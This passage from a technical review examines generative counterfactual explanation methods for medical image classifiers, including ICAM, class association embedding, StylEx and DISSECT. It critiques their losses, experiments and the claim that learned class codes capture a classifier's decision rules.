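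ICAM also uses rejection sampling during training, so that the generator practises with codes of the intended class.

### Simulated lesions

To find out which changes to DRIT mattered, Bass and colleagues added artificial lesions to brain slices from the Human Connectome Project, a collection of scans of healthy people. They used scans from 712 people for training, 88 for validation and 88 for testing. Two of the eight possible sites always had a lesion, and the others varied at random.

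Normalised cross-correlation measured how well the maps matched the true lesions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. DRIT has no classifier, so it has no accuracy score.

| Model | Classification accuracy | Match when removing lesions | Match when adding lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIT, 8-number code | – | 0.346 | 0.243 |
| DRIT, 80-number code | – | 0.380 | 0.272 |
| ICAM's network with DRIT's losses | – | 0.385 | 0.265 |
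| + classification layer and rejection sampling | 89.9% | 0.316 | 0.325 |
| + map penalty | 90.0% | 0.353 | 0.333 |
| + squared-error loss (full ICAM) | 95.0% | 0.435 | 0.332 |

The classification layer and rejection sampling improved the maps for adding lesions but worsened those for removing lesions. The largest later gain came from the squared-error loss, which is not specific to class. The standard deviation of the scores across people was about 0.1, as large as most of the improvements.

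Bass and colleagues also moved gradually from one class code to another. ICAM's maps changed smoothly from adding lesions to removing them, while DRIT's stayed much the same, which suggests that DRIT's content code still held information about the lesions. Yet DRIT's attribute codes separated the two classes clearly in a two-dimensional plot. The label claim therefore held for DRIT, but the output claim was weak because changing the attribute codes had little effect on the image.

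### Alzheimer's disease

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) scans the same patients repeatedly over several years, and some of them progress from MCI to Alzheimer's. Subtracting a patient's earlier scan from the later one gives a map of how the brain changed. Bass and colleagues trained ICAM on 257 Alzheimer's and 674 MCI scans, and compared its maps with the observed changes in 61 patients whose disease had progressed.

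For comparison, Bass and colleagues ran several saliency methods on a separate classifier and on ICAM's own class encoder. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation calculate how sensitive a classifier's output is to each part of the scan, and occlusion covers one block of the scan at a time.

| Method | Match, Alzheimer's to MCI | Match, MCI to Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, separate classifier | 0.360 | 0.354 |
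| Occlusion, ICAM's encoder | 0.235 | 0.310 |
| Integrated gradients, separate classifier | 0.378 | 0.404 |
| Integrated gradients, ICAM's encoder | 0.269 | 0.289 |
| Guided backpropagation, separate classifier | 0.541 | 0.532 |
| Guided backpropagation, ICAM's encoder | 0.295 | 0.301 |
| VA-GAN | 0.653 | – |
| ICAM-reg | 0.655 | 0.611 |
| ICAM | 0.683 | 0.652 |

ICAM's maps matched the observed changes best, although its lead over VA-GAN was small compared with the variation between patients. On visual inspection, ICAM detected changes in the hippocampus, ventricles and cortex, some of which VA-GAN missed.

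The comparison favoured the generative models in one respect. Bass and colleagues chose the versions of ICAM and VA-GAN whose maps matched best on a validation set, but chose the separate classifier used for the saliency methods by its accuracy, not by the quality of the resulting maps.

The scores also depend heavily on the procedure. Baumgartner and colleagues had reported only 0.27 for VA-GAN on ADNI data and warned against drawing conclusions from that score, because the observed changes were noisy. Bass and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their stricter selection of scans, all taken with stronger 3-tesla magnets. They also compared absolute values of the maps, which ignores whether a region became brighter or darker.

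Ageing is a further problem because the two scans of each patient were about two years apart. In ICAM-reg's training data, the Alzheimer's patients were also older on average than those with MCI (74.9 against 72.0 years). A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that without a comparison group who aged by the same amount but did not develop Alzheimer's, the maps might partly show age. Bass and colleagues later acknowledged that the observed changes include normal ageing.

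ICAM-reg classified only 60.7% of the scans correctly, and the separate classifier 61.7%. Guessing would give about 50%, since each test patient had one scan of each class. ICAM-reg's maps therefore match the disease much better than its accuracy would suggest, which makes them more useful as maps of Alzheimer's than as evidence of how the classifier reaches its answers.

ICAM-reg also predicted scores on a 30-point test of memory and thinking, with an average error of 2.82 points. Bass and colleagues describe this as comparable to the standard deviation of the test patients' scores, 3.64. This is a weak result, because if the scores followed a bell curve, always guessing the average would give an average error of about 2.9 points.

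### Age and premature birth

The model did much better with age. On scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, ICAM distinguished people aged 45–60 from those aged 70–80 with 94.3% accuracy. When ICAM translated scans from old to young, an independent classifier put 82.2% of the results in the young class. ICAM-reg, which used 21,388 scans, predicted age with an average error of 2.20 years, close to the best published result that Bass and colleagues cite (2.14 years).

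The ICAM-reg paper also uses the maps to examine unusual predictions. For two people aged 77, ICAM-reg predicted ages of 79 and 73. When it translated both scans to look young, the map for the person predicted to be 79 showed larger changes in the ventricles and cortex. This is a plausible explanation for the higher prediction, since ventricles widen and the cortex thins with age.

In another test, Bass and colleagues trained smaller versions of ICAM-reg with the boundary between young and old at 60, 65 or 70. The maps for a 66-year-old were very similar in all three, although the person counted as old in the first two and young in the third. The researchers take this as evidence of robustness. It also suggests that the maps describe ageing in general more than they describe the boundary a particular classifier has learned, though this comparison covers only one person.

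The newborn study used 699 scans from the developing Human Connectome Project, 143 of them from babies born before 37 weeks. ICAM-reg predicted each baby's gestational age at birth from a scan taken at or after 37 weeks. Its average error was 0.81 weeks, compared with 1.53 weeks for a plain network with the same design as ICAM-reg's class encoder.

Bass and colleagues also checked whether the maps revealed small white matter lesions, which are common in premature babies. The maps covered 80.5% of the lesion area in babies born at term and 73.4% in premature babies, but only 0.4% of what they marked was lesion. A map that marked four fifths of the brain at random would cover about as much, so this is weak evidence that ICAM-reg detects lesions. Bass and colleagues argue that the low precision is unsurprising because the model learned to predict age at birth, so its maps should also show widespread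 differences in tissue maturity.

### Explaining a classifier that is part of the model

In ICAM, the classifier under explanation consists of the class encoder and the classification layer. As with iCaps, the features it uses must therefore be in the class code. But the code can also contain features it does not use, as one of the NeurIPS reviewers explained. The classification layer computes a score

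w · c + b

where w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. Changing the class code by d changes the score by w · d. If d is perpendicular to w, the score stays exactly the same, however much the image changes. A class code of 640 numbers has 639 independent directions of this kind.

A code drawn from the opposite class will usually differ along these directions too, so the map can highlight features that don't affect the score, as in the opacity and scanner mark example.

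The table above includes saliency methods applied to ICAM's own classifier because reviewers asked Bass and colleagues for this comparison. The saliency maps matched the disease much less well than ICAM's maps did, which Bass and colleagues present as a point in ICAM's favour. But the classifier may respond to only part of the disease, and the saliency methods may be showing this correctly. Comparing both kinds of map with the disease can't determine which interpretation is right, because it doesn't test what the classifier uses.

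One result does compare the maps with the model's own predictions. Among the older people in UK Biobank, the average size of the map had a correlation of 0.306 with the age ICAM-reg predicted and 0.255 with the person's true age. If the maps reflected only real ageing, we would expect map size to correlate at least as strongly with true age. But the difference is small, and predicted age accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in map size. Map size also measures how much the scan changed, not which features changed, so the result gives little support to the claim that the class part holds the classifier's rules.

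Xie and colleagues later found that their own class codes predicted the class far better than ICAM-reg's. This calls into question even the claim that ICAM-reg's codes capture the class label, which the classification layer directly trains them to do.

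## Class association embedding: learning the split by swapping codes between images

Like ICAM, class association embedding uses an encoder for the class code, an encoder for the individual code, and one generator for all classes. Xie and colleagues drop ICAM's Gaussian prior on class codes, its penalty on the size of the change, and its content discriminator, which is trained to predict the class from the individual code. Instead, they rely mainly on swapping class codes between a very large number of image pairs.

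The model was trained separately on five datasets: retinal scans, two sets of brain scans, chest X-rays, and faces sorted by gender. The target classifier for each was a ResNet50, a standard image network.

### One training step

Each step uses two images of different classes, such as an X-ray x_A of a patient with pneumonia and an X-ray x_B of a healthy person.

1. The encoders turn the images into the codes (c_A, s_A) and (c_B, s_B).
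2. The generator draws two images with the class codes swapped, x′_A = G(c_B, s_A) and x′_B = G(c_A, s_B). Patient A should now have healthy lungs, and person B should have pneumonia.
3. The encoders turn these new images into codes as well. The individual code of x′_A, written s′_A, should equal s_A, and its class code should equal c_B.
4. The generator combines the original class codes with the new individual codes, giving x″_A = G(c_A, s′_A) and x″_B = G(c_B, s′_B).
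5. The results should match the original images x_A and x_B.

ICAM's version of this cycle takes both codes from the swapped images, while class association embedding takes only the individual code from them and takes the class code from the original image.

If one class has m images and the other has n, there are m × n possible pairs. The chest X-rays give about 5.2 million pairs of one healthy and one pneumonia image, and the retinal scans give 192 million pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan. For large datasets, Xie and colleagues train on a random sample of the pairs. When there are more than two classes, the model can learn them two at a time.

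A discriminator produces two outputs for each image. D_r estimates the probability that the image is real, and D_c gives a probability for each class.

### The losses

The encoders and generator minimise a weighted sum of six losses. The table gives them for image A, and image B has the same six with A and B exchanged.

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | difference between G(c_A, s_A) and x_A | 10 |
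| Class-code recovery | difference between E_c(G(c_A, s_B)) and c_A | 1 |
| Individual-code recovery | difference between E_s(G(c_B, s_A)) and s_A | 1 |
| Cycle | difference between G(c_A, E_s(G(c_B, s_A))) and x_A | 10 |
| Adversarial | −log of the probability D_r gives that G(c_B, s_A) is real | 1 |
| Classification | −log of the probability D_c gives that G(c_B, s_A) belongs to class B | 1 |

The first four losses add up absolute differences. The method explains a decision by comparing images, so any error in drawing the patient's anatomy would appear in the saliency map as if it mattered to the decision. For this reason, the two losses that compare images have the largest weights.

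The discriminator minimises a separate weighted sum, in which its error in telling real images from generated ones has a weight of 1 and its error in classifying real images has a weight of 2. D_c does not learn from generated images.

The class-code recovery loss works like ICAM's latent regression loss, except that it uses the codes of real images, because class association embedding has no prior to draw random codes from. ICAM has no loss for recovering the individual code.

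### Why mixed images should look wrong

None of the six losses directly measures how much class information the individual code contains. Xie and colleagues argue that the swaps still remove this information, through a process they call building-block coherency feature extraction.

The argument relies on the features of a class tending to occur together. The classification loss forces c to hold at least one feature that can change the class. If other class features remain in s, a swapped image will combine features of both classes. Such combinations are rare among real images, so the discriminator learns to recognise them, and the adversarial loss pushes the remaining class features out of s. The reconstruction loss still requires the generator to reproduce those features, so they have to move to c.

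In the earlier X-ray example, a lung opacity and a scanner mark each appear in 90% of pneumonia images and 10% of healthy ones. If c holds only the opacity and the mark remains in s, a swapped image gets its opacity from one class and its mark from the other.

| | Both features | Opacity only | Mark only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 41% | 9% | 9% | 41% |
| Swapped images | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% |

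A discriminator that labels an image "generated" whenever it has exactly one of the features is right 82% of the time. If the mark moves to c, the two rows become identical and the discriminator does no better than chance. The adversarial loss therefore strongly favours moving the mark.

The pressure is much weaker for features only loosely tied to the class. If the mark appeared in 55% of pneumonia images and 45% of healthy ones, the same discriminator would be right only 54% of the time. Training might then leave the mark in s, where it would reveal a little about the class.

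This mechanism also gives a reason to doubt the claim that the class code holds the classifier's rules. The adversarial loss moves the mark to c because the mark appears with the opacity in real images. It would do so even if the target classifier ignored the mark.

### A million numbers for the individual code

The class code has 8 numbers. The individual code has 1,048,576, arranged in a 256 × 64 × 64 grid. The input image has 256 × 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers if it has three colour channels, so the individual code is more than five times as large as the image. It could hold a complete copy of the image, including every sign of disease, and only the training losses discourage the encoder from storing one.

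The adversarial loss can't prevent this by itself. Suppose s stores the whole image and c stores only the name of the class. The generator can reproduce the stored image when its class matches c, erase an opacity when c encodes "healthy", and draw a typical opacity when c encodes "pneumonia" but the stored lungs are clear. Every swapped image could then look real and belong to the intended class, even though s contains all the class information.

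The recovery and cycle losses do penalise this arrangement. After the generator has erased patient A's opacity, the encoder must recover s_A, including the opacity's position and shape, from a picture of clear lungs. It can do this only if the generator left a hidden trace of the opacity in the picture. The cycle loss, which has a weight of 10, then requires the generator to redraw the same opacity. If c_A contains only the label "pneumonia", the generator will probably put the opacity in the wrong place. To satisfy both losses without a hidden trace, the model has to store the details of the opacity in c_A.

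In the verbal argument for building-block coherency, the discriminator is mainly responsible for separating the codes, but these two losses may contribute as much. Xie and colleagues don't report an ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures the effect), which could show how much each contributes.

The eight numbers in c may be too few to describe where an opacity is, how large and dense it is, and what its edges look like. Whatever doesn't fit in c still counts towards the reconstruction and cycle losses, so training favors keeping it in s and hiding it in the swapped picture. Bass and colleagues had replaced ICAM's plain list with a larger grid for a similar reason.

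The other weakness is that the individual-code recovery loss depends on the scale of s. If the encoder divided every entry of s by 1,000 and the generator multiplied it by 1,000 again, the images would not change, but the loss would fall to a thousandth of its value. Unless some layer of the network fixes the scale, s can therefore hold class information in very small values while adding almost nothing to the loss. ICAM adds noise to the individual code, which would mask such values, but Xie and colleagues do not mention adding any.

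Training a probe on s would directly test for leakage. Jung and colleagues did this for iCaps, but Xie and colleagues report only how well c predicts the class.

### Does a short code exclude irrelevant features?

The class code c can also contain features unrelated to the class. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't penalise these features, but they argue that the code's small size removes them, acting like an ℓ₀ penalty.

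An ℓ₀ penalty increases the training loss for every nonzero entry in a code, so training sets an entry to zero unless using it reduces the rest of the loss by more than the penalty. A fixed length of eight limits the code to eight entries but doesn't penalize using all eight instead of two. A single entry can also record more than one feature.

Suppose the width of the ribcage is unrelated to pneumonia, but the model stores it in c instead of s. When patient A's image is given person B's class code, A's ribcage takes on B's width. If the rest of the anatomy fits a ribcage of that width, the swapped image looks real and belongs to the intended class. The encoder can recover both codes from it, and putting c_A back restores the original width. All six losses are as low as they would be if the width were in s, so the objective does not determine which code stores such a feature.

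ICAM's map penalty and CSVAE's stronger KL penalty on the class code would both discourage this. Class association embedding relies instead on the class code's limited capacity. The code has only eight numbers, so training favors using them for features that change the class, while s has ample capacity for the rest.

That may be enough in practice. In the generated pictures Xie and colleagues show, outlines, skull shapes and facial expressions follow the individual code. But a few pictures can't rule out smaller irrelevant features in c. They don't prove their claim about sparsity, and they report no ablation of c's length, which is eight for all five datasets.

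### Does the class code preserve topology?

Xie and colleagues also claim that the two code-recovery losses make the embedding homeomorphic. A homeomorphism is a continuous one-to-one mapping whose inverse is also continuous. It can stretch or bend a shape but can't tear it or glue parts together. If the embedding is homeomorphic, a gradual change in the class code produces a gradual change in the image, and two groups of images that are connected to each other stay connected in the code space.

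The paper gives no proof, but there is a sound argument for a limited version of the claim. Suppose both recovery losses were exactly zero for every combination of codes:

E_c(G(c, s)) = c,  E_s(G(c, s)) = s

The encoders would then invert the generator exactly, so two different pairs of codes could never produce the same image. Because encoders and generators are normally continuous functions, the generator would be a homeomorphism between the pairs of codes and the images it produces.

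In practice, training only makes the average error small on the pairs it samples. Even a perfect homeomorphism need not preserve distances, so two codes could lie close together while their images differed greatly. It also would not guarantee that the class code holds the right features, since the model that stores ribcage width in c could satisfy both equations.

As evidence, Xie and colleagues point to plots of the class codes of retinal scans from four groups: normal retinas, drusen (small deposits under the retina), choroidal neovascularisation (abnormal growth of blood vessels) and diabetic swelling. The drusen codes lie beside the path from the normal group to the neovascularisation group. This matches the medical knowledge that drusen can develop into neovascularisation, which nobody had given the model.

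The result is interesting but weak evidence of topology. It concerns one relation between a few groups in one dataset. The plots use t-SNE, which draws codes in two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together, but can distort the distances between groups. A retina with drusen may also look more like a normal retina than one with abnormal vessels does. In that case, a code that recorded only the amount of visible damage would put the groups in the same order.

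Xie and colleagues found a less structured space in ICAM-reg and blame its lack of an individual-code recovery loss. They reason that without this loss, the individual codes become irregular and distort the class codes paired with them. But ICAM-reg also differs from class association embedding in its network, its class code and its use of a Gaussian prior, which pulls the codes of all classes towards the same bell-shaped distribution. Testing the explanation would require training class association embedding with and without the loss.

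### From codes to an explanation

To explain a decision about image A, the user picks an image B from another class and draws a line between their class codes:

c(t) = (1 − t) c_A + t c_B

where t runs from 0 to 1. The generator combines points along the line with s_A, giving a series of images x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, in which the patient stays the same while the signs of disease gradually change. The series can stop when the target classifier changes its answer. The saliency map is a weighted sum of the differences between neighbouring images,

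M = Σ w_k (x_{k+1} − x_k)

where w_k is proportional to the change in the classifier's probability at that step. Xie and colleagues often simplify this on a straight path and compare only the last image with the original. For convenience, they sometimes go directly to B's class code without looking for the point where the answer changes.

Once the model was trained, producing a map took an average of 25 milliseconds on a single NVIDIA TITAN Xp graphics card. Training took from 2.6 hours for the smaller set of brain scans to 18.7 hours for the faces.

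The method follows a path between classes to avoid what Xie and colleagues call local traps. A gradient-based method searches for the small change that lowers the classifier's confidence fastest. With that change, the confidence may dip slightly and then stop falling before the image reaches another class. A path towards real images of the other class is less likely to get stuck this way.

Xie and colleagues give the example of a classifier's decision on a retinal scan, explained with LIME, a method that hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. LIME highlighted both the lesion and an area outside the tissue. Covering the lesion changed the classifier's answer, but covering the other area only lowered its confidence, so they call that area a false positive.

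When a patch placed outside the tissue lowers the classifier's confidence, the result is misleading for a doctor looking for disease. For someone studying the classifier, the drop may be a real finding, because it suggests that something outside the tissue affects the output. It may also come from the patch itself, which makes the scan unlike those the classifier learned from. Either way, a method that can only change disease features would not reveal a dependence on anything outside the tissue.

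Weighting the steps by the classifier's response brings the target classifier into the explanation, and would help tell features apart if they appeared at different points along the path. But on a straight line, all eight entries of the class code change in proportion, so the opacity and the mark in the example may appear gradually together. No choice of weights could then show which of them changed the classifier's answer.

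Xie and colleagues describe their path as nearly the shortest that changes the class. But the training objective does not minimise the path's length, and a different choice of B gives a different path.

### True labels or the classifier's answers?

How much the class code can tell us about a particular classifier depends on what "class" means during training. There are three possibilities:

- The classes are the true labels in the dataset, and D_c is a new network trained on those labels.
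- The classes are the target classifier's predictions, which replace the true labels.
- The target classifier itself serves as D_c.

The paper can be read as training on either the target classifier's outputs or the correct class labels. Its formal problem definition uses y for the classifier's output and states that the method needs only images paired with these outputs. The loss for D_c, however, rewards it for giving real images their correct class. The paper also says that the target classifier "can be also directly used as Dc".

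Xie and colleagues do not state which version they used in their experiments, but their settings suggest that they trained D_c rather than using a finished target classifier. They use the same settings for every dataset, including a weight of 2 on D_c's classification error on real images, and a finished classifier would not need this training.

The published experiments most likely used true labels, and the official code, which xrt11 published as *XAI-CODE*, also supports this. Its instructions tell users to put images labeled normal and abnormal in separate folders, list each image's name and label in a text file, and then run the training program. The black-box model first appears several steps later, when the user generates a saliency map. A user could write the classifier's predictions in the label file, but the instructions don't suggest it.

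If so, the embedding describes the dataset, and anyone explaining a classifier trained on that dataset could use the same embedding. The explanations of the opacity classifier and the mark classifier could then differ only in the stopping point and the weights of the saliency map.

The method may also fail to explain the classifier's mistakes, which are the answers a doctor would most want explained. Suppose the classifier labels a pneumonia patient's X-ray healthy. An embedding trained on true labels should still place that X-ray among the pneumonia images. A path from there to the healthy group would start with an image the classifier already labels healthy, so its answer may not change along the path.

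Using the target classifier as D_c would connect the class code more closely to the classifier, because the generator would have to produce changes that affect the classifier's output. But training the generator requires calculating how each pixel affects D_c's output, which usually requires access to the network's internal weights. That conflicts with the claim that the method needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. The generator might also learn to change the classifier's output with faint patterns that have no medical meaning, if D_r failed to detect them. The adversarial loss would move the scanner mark into the class code whichever classifier served as D_c.

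One could test how closely the class code depends on the classifier by training embeddings for two classifiers that were trained on the same data but are known to use different features. If the class code represents a classifier's rules, the two embeddings should differ in those features. Xie and colleagues trained only one target classifier for each dataset, so their experiments can't show whether this happens.

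In an early version of the work, released in 2023, Xie and colleagues acknowledged that it was unknown how fully the embedding represents a model's behaviour. By 2024, they were concluding that the embedding can "emulate the behavior of the classifier with high precision", based partly on swap tests in which the target classifier usually gave the intended class. These results support the claim about the classifier's outputs, but they don't show how much of its behaviour the code leaves out.

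### Class-association manifold learning

In 2024, *A Weakly Supervised and Globally Explainable Learning Framework for Brain Tumor Segmentation* used the two codes to outline tumours. It mapped the class subspace by applying topological data analysis, a family of techniques for describing how a cloud of points connects, to the class codes of the whole dataset. The method finds the shortest path on this map from the patient's class code to that of a normal scan. It then generates a normal version of the patient's brain and compares it with the original to outline the tumour.

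A path of this kind follows the data, so it avoids regions that contain no real image's code. A straight line between two codes may cross such regions, where the generator has had little training. However, this method is meant to locate tumours, not to explain a classifier.

In May 2026, the same institute's team, led by Cai Yunpeng, presented class-association manifold learning, a successor to class association embedding, in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. A manifold is a smooth surface that may curve through a space of more dimensions. *Bridging the interpretability gap for medical artificial intelligence models* (2026) still separates "decision-related patterns" from individual backgrounds. It mainly adds a topology map, intended to represent all of a model's decision rules. A user moves across the map to generate contrastive examples, which are artificial versions of the same patient's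 data with different class features.

Such a map could show things that a single saliency map can't. For example, two subtypes of a disease might appear as separate branches, and a doctor could follow each branch to see which signs develop. The news release from the Chinese Academy of Sciences lists decision boundaries, subtype distributions and the typical appearance of lesions among the insights doctors can gain.

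A map that connects class codes only because they lie close together shows how patients resemble one another. To show a classifier's decision rules, the map must also record where the classifier's output changes, and the examples along a path must show which feature caused the change. The opacity and the mark could form a single branch because they usually occur together.

The team tested the method on a wider range of medical data than before:

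- photographs of the back of the eye
- optical coherence tomography angiography, which images the blood vessels of the retina
- chest X-rays
- brain tumour scans
- electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity
- gene expression profiles, which measure how active many genes are

Applying the method to heart signals and gene activity suggests that it does not depend on anything specific to images, though the results may be harder to interpret. A doctor can see an opacity disappear from an X-ray, but a change in the activity of hundreds of genes needs further analysis.

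According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the method compressed the decisions of deep learning models into eight dimensions and lost about 1% to 3% in accuracy. The Academy says other explainable methods lost about ten times as much accuracy and used three to ten times as many dimensions, which works out to a loss of roughly 10% to 30% and about 24 to 80 dimensions.

This is good evidence that eight numbers can hold most of the information needed for a diagnosis. Its implications for the original model depend on how the researchers measured accuracy. If they compared predictions from the eight numbers with the true diagnoses, a small loss means that the short code diagnoses patients nearly as well as the model does, but the two may still give different answers. For example, replacing the opacity classifier with the mark classifier would not reduce accuracy, although the two often disagree.

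A better test would compare the predictions with the model's own classifications, including its wrong ones. A loss of 1% to 3% on that measure would show that the code predicts nearly all of the model's classifications of those images. But the code might do this using features that only occur alongside the ones the model uses, so neither measure could confirm the release's claim that the class part holds every feature relevant to the model's decisions.

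The team also asked medical experts to evaluate explanations without telling them which method had produced each one. The Chinese Academy of Sciences reports that the experts consistently preferred the new method by a large margin, but does not give the number of experts, the number of cases or the size of the margin in its release.

Blinding prevents experts from favouring a method they have heard is better. Their preference suggests that the explanations are clear and medically sensible, which is valuable in a tool for doctors. But an expert can't tell from a picture whether the classifier used the highlighted features. A radiologist would probably prefer a map that marks a lung opacity to one that marks a corner of the X-ray, even if the classifier had used only the corner.

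*Bridging the interpretability gap for medical artificial intelligence models* also reports that the method extracted knowledge that was unknown during the model's training but is consistent with medicine. This could help researchers discover new signs or subtypes of a disease.

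## Methods that learn the latent features from the classifier itself

Class association embedding sorts the features of a dataset before using the target classifier. Other methods start with a trained classifier, keep it fixed, and look for latent features that change its output. This should exclude features that are associated with the class but don't affect the classifier, so these methods come closer to supporting the claim that the features hold the classifier's rules.

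### StylEx

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) presents StylEx, which builds on StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic images. StyleGAN2 controls each image through many numbers called style coordinates. Wu and colleagues had already shown that changing a single coordinate often changes a single recognisable attribute.

An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns from images alone, so it may not draw the details a classifier depends on. Lang and colleagues added an encoder E, which lets them edit real images, and brought the classifier C into the generator's training in two ways:

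- The generator receives the classifier's output together with the encoder's vector, and reconstructs the image as x′ = G(E(x), C(x)).
- An extra loss, KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x)), penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the reconstruction and the original.

These additions encourage the generator to draw what the classifier responds to. They don't remove anything else, because the coordinates still have to describe the whole picture. The separation comes afterwards, from a search called AttFind. To explain the class "dog", AttFind starts with images that the classifier does not call dogs:

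1. It moves one style coordinate up and then down in each image, and records the change in the classifier's score for "dog". It repeats this for every coordinate.
2. It averages the changes over the images, and ignores any coordinate that raises the average in both directions.
3. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise.
4. It sets aside the images for which this one change raised the score by more than a threshold, and repeats the search on the rest.

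In the chest X-ray example, one coordinate might control the opacity and another the scanner mark. AttFind would then select the opacity coordinate for the opacity classifier and the mark coordinate for the mark classifier. A class code learned from the dataset can't make this distinction. But if the generator used a single coordinate for both features, AttFind would select it for both classifiers.

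Lang and colleagues tested how often changing up to ten coordinates changed a classifier's prediction, using 1,000 random images. They compared StylEx with two alternatives based on an ordinary StyleGAN2, one using AttFind and the other using a method from Wu and colleagues that selects the coordinates whose values differ most between the labels.

| Classifier | StylEx | Ordinary generator, AttFind | Ordinary generator, selected by label |
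|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal swelling | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Age, as perceived | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Gender, as perceived | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

The two columns for the ordinary generator show that the label claim can hold when the output claim mostly fails. On faces, changing the coordinates most closely associated with the label rarely changed the classifier's answer, while changing coordinates selected for their effect on the answer usually did. Including the classifier in training made almost no difference on faces but was essential for retinal scans, where the ordinary generator produced only healthy eyes.

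Lang and colleagues also ran two user studies. In the first, people watched two animations of the same attribute changing, then picked which of two further animations showed that attribute. They were right 91.6% to 98.3% of the time with StylEx, and 65% to 91% with the label-based selection. In the second, people described each change in one to four words. Everyone used "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier, and all but one of StylEx's coordinates had a word that appeared in every description.

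The studies show that people can recognise the changes, but the visible change may not be what altered the classifier's output. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) that powerful generators can produce adversarial examples that still look like ordinary members of the dataset. Adversarial examples are images altered to mislead a classifier without a meaningful change. A coordinate that adds glasses, for example, might also add a faint pattern that the classifier responds to.

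### DISSECT

AttFind looks for useful features after the generator has finished training. *DISSECT*, by Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), learns several of them during training. The user chooses a number of concepts, K. The generator receives an image, the number k of a concept, and a target probability α, and should change the image along that concept until the classifier f gives the probability α. If x̄ is the new image, the loss is

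−α log f(x̄) − (1 − α) log(1 − f(x̄))

(The paper prints this without the minus signs.) Other losses require the images to be realistic and require the generator to recover the original image when it restores the original probability.

Nothing so far prevents all K concepts from being the same. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore trained another network, the concept disentangler R, to look at an image before and after a change and identify which concept produced it. The generator and R share the loss

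CE(k, R(x, x̄)) + CE(k, R(x̄, x̃))

where CE is the cross-entropy and x̃ is the image after the generator has restored the original probability. If two concepts produce similar changes, R confuses them and the loss rises. Jung and colleagues had used a similar network in iCaps to keep the entries of the class code distinct.

In a first test, a classifier accepted pictures of coloured shapes if the shape was red or the floor was cyan. DISSECT found both features, while EPE-mod, a similar model without the disentangler, learned the same feature twice.

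A second test used a biased smile classifier. Ghandeharioun and colleagues selected its training faces from CelebA so that every smiling person had blond hair or a fringe, and nobody else had either. One of DISSECT's concepts mainly turned hair blond and the other added a fringe. A network trained afterwards to distinguish the two concepts was 95.0% accurate for DISSECT, compared with 18.7% for EPE-mod. The correlation between the requested probability and the classifier's output was 0.84 for DISSECT. It was 0.00 for CSVAE, the model by Klys and colleagues that reserves a subspace for each label, perhaps partly because of CSVAE's poor image quality.

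The third test used more than 2,600 artificial images of skin lesions, in which surgical markings appeared more often beside melanomas. DISSECT found these markings as well as the jagged borders, asymmetry and uneven colour that define melanoma in this dataset.

These tests are stronger than a swap test because the experimenters built the shortcut into the data. But the method can also produce features that don't affect the classifier. Suppose a user asks for two concepts to explain the opacity classifier. Both must change its output, so both have to add an opacity. The generator could keep them distinct by adding the scanner mark to only one. The user would then see a concept involving the mark, even though the mark has no effect on the classifier. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that DISSECT may miss some biases and that its concepts may not be meaningful. They did not run a user study.

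### Does changing one feature at a time miss interactions?

Xie and colleagues object to methods, such as StylEx and a version of it for chest X-rays, that flip latent features one at a time and observe the effect. They argue that these methods depend on how the generator arranges its features, ignore interactions between features, and often produce a long list. They present class association embedding as the alternative because it gathers the features into a compact pattern that changes as a whole.

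Testing features one at a time can miss interactions between them. Suppose a third X-ray classifier labels an image "pneumonia" only when it has both an opacity and a scanner mark. Adding just one of these to an image with neither has no effect, so testing each alone would suggest that neither matters. If the classifier instead needs only one of the two, removing either from an image that has both changes nothing. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this second case, in which a picture with a red shape and a cyan floor stays accepted until both colours change. They report that DISSECT found concepts that changed different combinations of colours.

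StylEx can combine features through a procedure called Subset selection. Once AttFind has produced a list of attributes, Subset selection changes the most influential one in the image, then the one that adds most to the effect, and continues until the predicted class changes. In one example, three changes to a diseased leaf each had a small effect, but together they changed the prediction to healthy. For ten attributes, this takes at most 55 trials (10 + 9 + … + 1), while testing every combination would take 1,023.

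StylEx handles many combinations of features, but not features that matter only together. Its subset selection works when each feature makes some difference when added to those already chosen. It can fail for the classifier that needs both features, because neither makes a difference alone at the first step. Those features may not even be candidates for selection, since AttFind also tests each coordinate alone.

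StylEx does need a long list of attributes for some classifiers. Ten were enough to change the classifier's answer on most images of faces, leaves and retinas, but changing it on 94% of the cat and dog images took 40. StylEx also took longer to train than class association embedding on all five datasets that Xie and colleagues used, with training times between 20.0 and 49.5 hours.

The best reply to Xie and colleagues is that changing everything at once doesn't explain interactions either. A swap that adds both the opacity and the mark changes the answer of the opacity classifier, the mark classifier and the classifier that needs both. To tell them apart, an investigator must change each feature alone and then both together, and calculate

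f(both) − f(opacity only) − f(mark only) + f(neither)

where f is 1 for "pneumonia" and 0 for "healthy". The result is 0 for the opacity classifier and the mark classifier, 1 for the classifier that needs both, and −1 for one that needs either. This requires features that the investigator can change separately, which StylEx and DISSECT try to provide and a single class code does not.

Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, train a small network to predict how to move an image's latent code to change any chosen combination of named attributes, while the generator stays fixed. They then calculate two probabilities. A feature's necessity is how often removing it changes the classifier's answer from positive to negative, and its sufficiency is how often adding it does the reverse.

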